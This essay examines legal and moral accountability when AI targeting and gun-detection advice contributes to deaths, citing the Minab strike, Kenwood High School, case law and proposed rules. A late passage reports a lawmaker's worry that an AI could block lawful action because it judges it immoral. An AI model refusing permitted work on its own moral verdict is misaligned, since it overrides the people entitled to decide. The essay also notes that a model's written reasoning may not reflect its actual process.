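Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but it doesn't dispute that the duty to take precautions binds all states, according to *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026).

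"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so the law required less checking from them than from a staff with months to prepare a target list. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that this is why the Minab strike is so hard to defend. The building was a fixed target, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school.

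The duty also extends beyond the person who gives the final order. Just Security assigns part of it to Central Command's targeting officers and lawyers, and to the commanders who approved the target. It adds that a lawyer who reviewed the target using the same old entry would not have found the mistake. Legal review therefore adds little protection if the lawyer sees only the same faulty data as everyone else.

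Courts judge commanders by what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. In the Galić case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected an attack to cause excessive civilian harm. Under that standard, a commander can't plead ignorance of something that a quick look at the file would have shown.

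Relying on an AI recommendation is easier to defend if someone has measured the system's errors in similar conditions and the reviewer has compared the output with the evidence. It is unreasonable to rely on a system for a check it doesn't perform, at least if the user knew this or could easily have asked. An analyst isn't justified in ignoring a picture that plainly contradicts the system's label, even if the system is very accurate.

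Some lawyers, responding in Just Security to an open letter about the war, think critics have been too quick to condemn the Minab strike. They point out that a mistake breaks the law only if it was unreasonable, and that judging that requires more inquiry into the intelligence. Their objection was fair while little was known. Later reports of ignored warnings make it much weaker, although the Pentagon's evidence is still secret.

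### When a mistake becomes a war crime

A state can break the law of war without any individual committing a war crime. Rona, who helped draft the International Criminal Court's (ICC) detailed definitions of crimes, writes that the drafters left out the failure to take precautions because they considered the standard too vague for criminal punishment. Such a failure can still help prove another crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

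Most of the legal argument about Minab concerns the difference between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person should have been aware of it but wasn't.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had been reckless in striking the school. It found that the country failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*), and described this failure as "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It also found that the United States struck the building while "aware of a substantial risk" that it was civilian (quoted in Reuters, 2026, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*).

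The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack had been committed, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. It had no answers from the US government and no access to the Pentagon's inquiry. Early news reports of its findings may contain errors. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) was corrected to replace a reference to an Iranian commander with one to the school's proximity to a naval complex.

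Even lawyers who are very critical of the war found the mission's reasoning weak. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects that reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict. According to a summary of Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

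Courts have defined the mental state required for a war crime differently, which is part of the problem. Just Security argues that the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in Galić that a "wilful" attack on civilians can include a reckless one. The ICC could not try the case anyway, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

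A prosecutor would also have to show who was aware of the risk. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 didn't order the strike, and the people who ordered it may never have seen the analyst's note. What different employees knew may together be enough to hold a state responsible, but a criminal conviction requires proof of what the defendant knew. The reported warnings to re-verify old intelligence would therefore be the strongest evidence, if investigators could show which officials received them.

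Overtrust makes recklessness harder to prove. A reviewer who sincerely believed that Maven had compared the entry with recent images may have been careless, but was not consciously ignoring a risk. The case for recklessness would be much stronger against a commander who knew that Maven made no such comparison and that staff believed it did.

For American troops, dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code covers people who knew or should have known their duty and negligently failed to perform it. Just Security notes that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, but they would have to attribute the failure to a particular person. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so it would not apply to a civilian intelligence analyst or an employee of Palantir.

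Rona argues that a future administration could go further and use the US War Crimes Act. The act refers to a 1907 treaty that requires armies to spare certain buildings as far as possible, including those dedicated to art, science or charity. Schools are not on the list, but Rona thinks including them would be reasonable. This is a bold reading, and no prosecution looks likely soon. Just Security notes that the act excludes liability for collateral damage and lawful attacks.

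### Commanders, suppliers and the state

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, answer for such crimes only if they knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

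Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst who approved the tanker strike made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and software can't commit one. But commanders remain responsible for their own decisions, such as giving reviewers 20 seconds per target or lowering a cut-off score to make the list longer.

Rona therefore thinks that those who set the policies behind the Minab strike are more exposed to prosecution than those who carried it out. A Lawfare article urged investigators to consider whether Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection had contributed to the strike. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, and linked this to the cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role. A prosecutor would still have to show that the specialists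 would probably have found the school.

The closest precedent suggests that criminal charges are unlikely. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav military supply office. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew were not to blame for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency's officials had supplied the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation. If a court applied the same reasoning to a database or an AI system, almost everyone involved in the decision could blame someone else.

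Makers of military systems are even harder to hold liable in American courts. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped to build the ship's combat system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. State payments can help families, but they give the supplier little reason to fix its product. An army that wants to create that incentive has to include duties to disclose errors and penalties for hiding them in the contract.

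### What US police officers may rely on

American courts judge police force by the standard in Graham v. Connor (1989). Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Officers injured him before learning that nothing had happened at the shop. The Supreme Court ruled that courts should ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without using hindsight. Relevant facts include the seriousness of the suspected crime and whether the person posed an immediate threat.

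A false alert can therefore protect the officer who shoots. If a dispatcher reports a man with a gun, a reasonable officer will see more danger in the man's sudden movement with a phone. The shooting may be lawful even though a better-worded alert would have prevented it. In that case, the fault may lie with the dispatcher or whoever designed the procedure.

In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must consider all the circumstances of a police shooting, including what happened before the shot. A Texas officer had stopped Ashtian Barnes after an alert about unpaid tolls, jumped onto the car's doorsill as it began to move, and shot him. The lower courts had considered only the two seconds or so in which the officer was clinging to the car.

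The Barnes ruling helps both sides. The Court observed that earlier events may make ambiguous behaviour look threatening or harmless. An alert could make it look threatening, and a cancelled alert could make it look harmless. A court can now also consider whether officers had ten minutes to watch a house, as the Chicago lawsuit alleges, or ran straight at a group of teenagers. The Court did not decide how much it matters that an officer created the danger, which may be the central issue after a rushed response to an unverified alert.

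Qualified immunity may protect an officer who used unreasonable force from paying damages, unless the officer violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Showing that a right was clearly established usually requires an earlier case with similar facts, and such cases are scarce when the technology is new. A judge can also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law, which leaves the next victim without a precedent too.

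Green v. San Francisco (2014) can help anyone stopped because of a false alert. The plate reader's image of Denise Green's car was blurred, and the sergeant who stopped her had followed the car without reading the full plate. A federal appeals court overturned a ruling for the city and its officers. It held that a jury could find the stop unjustified and the force excessive, and it refused the sergeant immunity at that stage. San Francisco later settled for nearly $500,000. The decision binds federal courts in only nine western states, but its reasoning applies wherever officers know that a machine makes mistakes and can check its output by looking at the car, which they should do before drawing their guns.

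A gun alert alone may not justify even a search. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous caller's claim that a young man at a bus stop had a gun did not justify frisking him. A camera alert differs because a reviewer can inspect the image and a city can measure how often the system is right. If nobody has done either, officers have little reason to treat the alert as stronger evidence than an anonymous call. The Court left room for different rules in schools, so the case doesn't settle what officers could do at Kenwood.

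Poor record-keeping can also make reliance unreasonable. In Arizona v. Evans (1995), the Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence found after a computer wrongly showed an arrest warrant. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that police could not reasonably rely on a system that had no way of keeping its records accurate and routinely led to false arrests. The case concerned evidence in a criminal trial, not damages, but her point would apply to a stolen-car list that nobody updates.

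Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but they are liable under federal civil-rights law only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. One dispatcher's mistake usually isn't enough. A standing instruction to send armed officers to every camera alert without checking it first might be enough, particularly if the city already knew that most of the alerts were false.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

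Some philosophers fear that learning machines could cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict or control it.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon killed people who had surrendered, the programmers might have warned that it could behave unpredictably, and the commander might not have chosen those victims. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death.

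With decision support, a person approves each attack, but there can still be a gap in responsibility if that person had no means of discovering the error. In the Airwars story, the analyst could not read the dialect behind the translation, so calling that analyst responsible would fill the gap only formally.

Someone always chose to put the system into use. Suppose tests show a 2% error rate and a commander uses the software for 1,000 strikes. The commander can't know which targets will be wrong, but should expect about 20 of them to be. The commander is still responsible for accepting that number of mistakes, or for failing to find out how many to expect.

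A death that follows wrong advice may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare the problem with engineering, in which society tolerates a small risk that a sound bridge will fail. If a commander had good evidence that the software would reduce civilian deaths, and used it carefully, there may be nobody to blame for the mistakes that remain. The state still owes the family an explanation and compensation.

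In practice, the bigger danger is that so many people share responsibility that none of them feels it. Rona considers this a risk in itself, because people who are unlikely to answer for a mistake have less reason to prevent one. Rona also expects armed forces to favour AI that classes too many things as targets, since they face few of the lawsuits and market pressures that restrain companies. This prediction is plausible, but it is based on incentives, not on evidence about any particular system.

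### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Elish (2019) called this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel suggested so. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Blaming the operators alone would not have fixed the misleading light.

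The operator is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and its safety driver was watching a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The people who had relied on one person to stay alert during hours of uneventful driving were also at fault.

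The principal at Kenwood High School could easily have become a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. The principal did miss the cancellation, but the district had chosen to send alerts as text messages that a phone could hide. Officials also do the opposite and blame the machine for their own failures. At Minab, "Maven didn't flag it" may be true, but it doesn't explain why nobody had assigned a person to check.

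### Blamed for overruling the machine

A person who overrides correct advice may face more blame than one who makes the same mistake without any advice. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version about a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had detected it.

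A radiologist who reads that result has a reason to report whatever the AI flags. A police officer or analyst may feel the same pressure more strongly. If an officer dismisses a gun alert and a student is shot, the log will show that the alert was correct, but colleagues may call it caution if the officer responds to a false alert with a drawn gun.

This can distort the decision to use force. In the earlier example, the formula for weighing harms set the threshold for shooting at a 90% probability of a real threat. If an officer expects three times as much blame for ignoring a correct alert as for shooting on a false one, the same formula, with blame in place of harm, gives a threshold of 25%. Between 25% and 90%, the officer would expect less blame for shooting, even though holding fire would be the better choice for the public.

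Fear of blame also makes people obey warnings that a target may be civilian. Obeying such a warning is usually less dangerous, but it can leave colleagues exposed to a real attack.

Publishing the system's error rate could help. In Bernstein's experiment, the share of volunteers who sided with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when the researchers also explained how often the AI's positive findings were false. The effect was much smaller in a version about lung cancer. The volunteers were judging an imaginary doctor, so the figures may not apply to a real jury or a military board, but publishing the rate is still sensible. An agency that wants people to disagree with the system should judge an override by the evidence available at the time, whatever happens later. It should also examine mistakes equally closely whether staff followed the advice or rejected it.

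### What an investigator needs to see

Investigators can't tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one without a record of the decision. Statements afterwards aren't enough, because the advice itself can make people more confident, as it did with Holbrook's volunteers. The software should therefore save the following automatically:

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The exact screen, including the label, the confidence score and the dates of the sources | Whether the person could have noticed the error |
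| The software version, the alert threshold and any later changes | Whether the system worked as it had in testing |
| The person's own judgement before seeing the advice, and their confidence in it | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| Every image and document they opened, and for how long | Whether they checked the evidence |
| The time of each alert, approval, order, cancellation and shot | Whether anyone could have stopped the attack or the police response |
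| What each person told the next, in the original words | Where a doubt or warning disappeared |
| Reasons for accepting or refusing the advice | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |

Investigators must use the confidence score the reviewer saw. If they run the case through a newer version of the software, they may get a different score and blame the reviewer for ignoring a warning that never appeared.

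Exact times matter especially when an attack has several stages. Accounts of the Minab attack differ on the number of missiles, but Just Security reports that children survived the first impact and were sheltering in a prayer room when the next missile hit it. Logs could show whether anyone reassessed the target between launches or could still have diverted the later missiles.

A log from the targeting software can't show that a warning went unread in another database, so investigators need that database's records as well. They also need some independence from the unit that made the mistake. The Pentagon chose a general from outside Central Command to lead the Minab inquiry, according to *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026).

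With a good record, investigators can run a fairer test than asking whether the reviewer should have known better. They can show the saved screen to 20 similarly trained reviewers who don't know what happened, mixing it with other cases and setting the same time limit. If 16 approve the strike, the main fault probably lies with the system, the training or the time limit. If only one does, the original reviewer's judgment is more likely to be at fault. A second group could judge the case without the AI's recommendation, which would show how much the advice contributed to the mistake.

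## Rules for allowing, limiting and stopping AI advice

Most rules written specifically for military AI concern weapons that attack on their own, and few limit software that advises a person to attack. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when an early-warning computer gave a false alarm of an American missile launch. The 2024 agreement would not have restricted that computer, because it could only give warnings.

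The general law of war applies to every attack, whatever advice came before it. The table shows whether each of several more specific rules covers advice.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US Defense Department | Only advice from the weapon itself |
| House draft of the 2027 defence act | US Defense Department | Yes, if it becomes law |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No |
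| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | States that endorsed it, voluntarily | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Police and dispatch centres, but not armed forces | Yes, for listed uses |
| Maryland's face-recognition law | Police in Maryland | Yes, but only for faces |

### The Pentagon's own rules

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Semi-autonomous functions include pointing out possible targets to an operator, so the directive covers some advice when it comes from the weapon itself.

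The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover separate software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They blame this gap on the mistaken belief that software preserves human judgement as long as it doesn't carry out the attack. The directive's scope clause, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also excludes unarmed drones, even though their images may lead to a strike. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA or police either.

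In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to speed up its use of AI. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that the question was now how to extend AI-enabled warfare to more than three million users, and no longer whether it worked. Four months later, Pentagon investigators reportedly named overreliance on AI as one cause of the Minab strike.

The requirement for human judgement probably still stands, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the January memo apparently removed it. In a June letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) still described the directive as calling for such judgement. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. The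 requirement concerns weapons, so removing it would change little for users of a system like Maven.

The new Autonomous Warfare Command does not fill the gap either. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it in September to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planners intended to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. Lawmakers could ask then who will set rules for the software that finds targets for those systems. Their leverage is limited, because the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law.

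### Proposals in Congress

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 ordered a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. According to LawAI, the act also covers test environments, security requirements for AI purchases and waivers of the autonomous-weapons policy. These provisions may improve the software, but they don't set conditions for acting on its recommendations.

A House draft of the 2027 act would come closer. It would require Pentagon guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft names target development and recommendations to engage, so it clearly covers Maven. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself and could make them weak.

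Other proposals would require the military to record mistakes. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents. An amendment by Ansari (2026), a Democratic representative, would require an unclassified report on false positives, false negatives and their consequences, with a classified annex if necessary. In the Senate, Gillibrand (2026) introduced a separate bill, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence*, on the Pentagon's use of AI. All three proposals date from mid-2026 and would be binding only if they became law.

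Lawmakers disagree about how urgently such rules are needed. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes one who complained that Congress had set no "clear statutory framework" for AI in lethal operations. Republican Representative Rob Wittman was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. Both can be right, because a person can approve every strike even if no rule specifies what that person must check.

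Witnesses also warned Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They apparently spoke at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which names decision-support systems as a concern. The commission is a bipartisan group of House members that cannot advance bills. The five listed witnesses came from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so they could explain the danger but probably not how carefully analysts check Maven's output.

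### International talks and British plans

In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked the plan. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

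Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered AI advice. The UN describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes any system whose user approves each attack. An army could therefore comply by having a person press a button to approve an attack every 20 seconds, unless the treaty also defined what that person must be able to do.

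After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. But it accepts decision-support systems, as long as they support human judgement instead of replacing it.

The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on military AI more broadly, though they don't legally bind states. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI, and resolution 80/58 led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a submission to those talks, draws on the group's research into Israel's digital tools.

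The international text that deals most directly with AI advice is a voluntary declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, which covers decision-support systems, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to resist automation bias, but nobody is required to test whether the training works.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has had a directive on dependable AI since 2024 that covers decision support as well as weapons. The government is also building a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry cannot calculate how often its target recommendations are wrong, which would undermine any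 rule on accuracy.

### Police rules and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It treats some police uses as high-risk, including face recognition and software that assesses the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending. Software that dispatches police or ambulances, or prioritises calls, is also high-risk. A camera that recognises guns but not people is harder to classify. It might count as dispatch software if its alerts send officers directly, but perhaps not if a reviewer decides whether to send them.

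Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since volunteers in the face-matching experiment were influenced by the AI even after researchers told them to ignore it. A stronger rule in the same article requires two qualified people to verify a face-recognition match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt police if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

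These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses like these, so an agency should check which date now applies to its system.

In the United States, rules on police use of AI differ by place and technology. Maryland police can't use a face-recognition match to establish grounds for an arrest unless they also have independent evidence. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested, forbids arrests based only on a match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Neither rule would have stopped the police response at Kenwood High School, because both cover face recognition and the software there recognised an object.

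Some cities regulate surveillance technology of all kinds. Oakland, California, requires police to get the city council's approval before acquiring it. Such a law can cover gun detectors and lets elected officials refuse a purchase, but it adds little protection if the council approves one without asking for error rates.

### What suppliers can forbid

A supplier's terms of use can restrict AI advice even if the law doesn't. In 2024, for example, Microsoft barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.

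In the most prominent dispute over such terms, Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. On February 27, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed an agreement with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

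Each side had a serious argument. A company may know better than its customer where its model fails, and it can refuse to sell a product for a job the product can't do safely. But a private company is not accountable to voters, and an army can't easily plan a war around software whose supplier might forbid a particular use.

The restriction on weapons did not cover decision support. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's order, and Claude, used within Maven, reportedly suggested targets. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a supplier's well-known "red line" protects it from bad advice. It also needs a contract that covers what happens if the supplier withdraws the model, since analysts who have stopped practising their work without it may struggle.

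### Stricter rules and their costs

A ban on recommendations to use lethal force would be the simplest rule to enforce, because inspectors could check what the screen shows instead of measuring how carefully people think. A ban would also remove the pressure that reversed so many decisions in Holbrook's experiments. But a label such as "missile" is a recommendation too, and a ban that allowed such labels would achieve little. If the ban covered labels, a Patriot crew with one minute to act would have to interpret raw radar data, and might shoot down more friendly aircraft or fail to stop a real missile.

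Allowing only advice to hold fire would keep some of the benefit. When a wrongful killing is worse than a missed threat, such advice needs much less proof than advice to shoot, as the earlier calculations showed. Republican Representative John McGuire worries that AI could prevent US forces from taking lethal action because a model considers it immoral, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. His concern is a good reason to let a person overrule the warning and to make the software present evidence about the target instead of a moral verdict.

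Warnings also do harm if people stop checking targets that the software doesn't flag. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of civilian targets when working alone, but when using the software they catch only 20% of those it fails to flag. The software would then have to flag more than 75% of civilian targets to reduce mistaken strikes.

Licensing would allow any kind of advice once a unit had passed a test that included wrong recommendations, like the one described earlier. The experiments support this option best, because the effect of advice varies so much between groups. A licence must apply to a particular software version, task and group of users. Otherwise an agency could test careful experts on clear images and then give the system to tired beginners. Enemies will also change their behaviour after the test, so its results may stop applying. An outside body should run the test, since a unit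 that has already bought the software has an interest in passing.

Mandatory incident reports would help other units avoid a known failure. They should include errors that someone caught in time, such as the false report about the Chinese ship. They should also give the total number of AI recommendations, so that others can calculate the error rate. Armed forces could share the details in secret and publish the counts, since public details might teach enemies how to fool the software. People may hide mistakes that could end their careers, so a prompt, honest report should count in their favour.

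Leaving the decision to commanders has advantages because they know the terrain, the enemy and how much time their staff have, and they remain responsible for the attack. But one commander will rarely see enough cases to notice that a system is wrong one time in 50, and may never find out who was in a building. Commanders also adopt other people's assumptions, as some staff at Central Command did when they expected Maven to flag old data. Someone above them should therefore set minimum checks and collect reports of errors, while commanders remain free to require more checks.

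As minimum checks, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, to have operators review every AI-generated target at each stage, and to preserve logs and the model's written reasoning. Naming a person is useful only if that person has the time and authority to refuse. The written reasoning can help a reviewer, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

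### Do slower forces lose?

A limit on pace would require the minimum review time and the cap on cases described earlier. The main objection is that an enemy without such limits would strike first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that the case for military AI is serious, because AI processes information at a scale and speed no human team can match. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want tighter rules, also write that faster decisions can bring a decisive advantage against a strong enemy.

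An enemy missile launcher might stay in one place for 30 minutes. If staff without AI take 25 minutes to find it and ten to check the target, it escapes. If AI finds it in five minutes, staff can still spend ten on the check and strike with 15 minutes to spare. But an enemy with equally fast AI that skipped the check could strike ten minutes sooner, which could decide who survives a duel between launchers.

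The objection is therefore strongest for incoming missiles and for targets that move or are about to fire, and weak for a fixed target such as the school at Minab. A pace limit should have an exception for immediate danger, a short minimum time for mobile targets and a much longer one for planned targets.

Acting quickly also wastes weapons if the targets are wrong. Suppose software recommends 100 targets, 20 of them mistakes, and a check removes 16 of the mistakes along with four real targets. An army with 80 missiles would hit about 64 real targets without the check and 76 with it. Checking makes this army more effective and safer for civilians, provided the real targets don't escape during the check.

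Summers argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight when decisions are made at machine speed. He thinks they should redesign it, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must remain human. Redesigning oversight is more realistic than expecting reviewers to check ever faster. Software could search for evidence that a target is civilian while the staff decide whether the strike is worth the harm it would cause. If there are still more targets than anyone can examine, the agency has to accept a slower pace or admit that nobody is really reviewing them.

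### A sample rule for one police department

This rule is for a county police department that wants to receive gun alerts from school cameras. The numbers are suggestions that a department should adjust to its own risks and staff.

**Permitted use**

1. An alert may prompt a trained reviewer to examine the image. An alert that no reviewer has confirmed never justifies sending armed officers. No alert, even a confirmed one, is enough by itself to justify pointing a gun at someone.
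2. Officers respond immediately to gunfire or a credible witness report, whatever the software shows.

**Starting**

3. The department first logs alerts for 60 days without sending anyone. Testers carry replica guns past the cameras 100 times in varied conditions, and the department publishes the results.
4. In a test that mixes true and false alerts, reviewers confirm at least 90 of 100 true ones and cancel at least 90 of 100 false ones.
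5. In 60 consecutive drills, a cancellation reaches the dispatcher and every responding car within one minute.
6. The chief names one person to answer for the system, and the county council approves its use for 12 months.

**Pausing**

7. Any reviewer, dispatcher or supervisor may stop the alerts. They must do so if officers continue to respond after a cancellation, if an officer points a gun at someone because of a false alert, or if the supplier changes the software without a new test.
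8. Each month, reviewers judge 20 false alerts from the archive, mixed with true ones. The department stops the alerts if reviewers cancel fewer than 15 of the false ones.
9. During a pause, school staff call the police as they did before the system existed. Only the chief may restart the alerts, in writing, after an outside reviewer confirms that the department has fixed the cause.

**Ending**

10. The department ends its use of the system if the same failure causes a second pause within 12 months, if the supplier withholds logs from investigators, or if the council does not renew its approval.

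Passing the test in point 4 would not remove the need for officers to keep their distance and watch the person's hands. With the detector and base rate from the earlier school example, only about 46% of the alerts that reviewers confirmed would involve real guns. Sixty drills without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%, so dispatchers should continue to ask for a reply to every cancellation.

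The monthly test in point 8 would rarely cause a needless pause, because reviewers who still cancelled 90% of false alerts would fail it about 1% of the time. If their rate fell to 60%, they would fail it about 87% of the time.

A military targeting cell could use the same structure, with archived targets instead of replica guns. The cell would have to pause after striking a target that someone had flagged as civilian, or after finding that nobody had done a required check. An officer outside the cell's chain of command should approve the restart, because a commander who is short of targets has a strong reason to resume too early.
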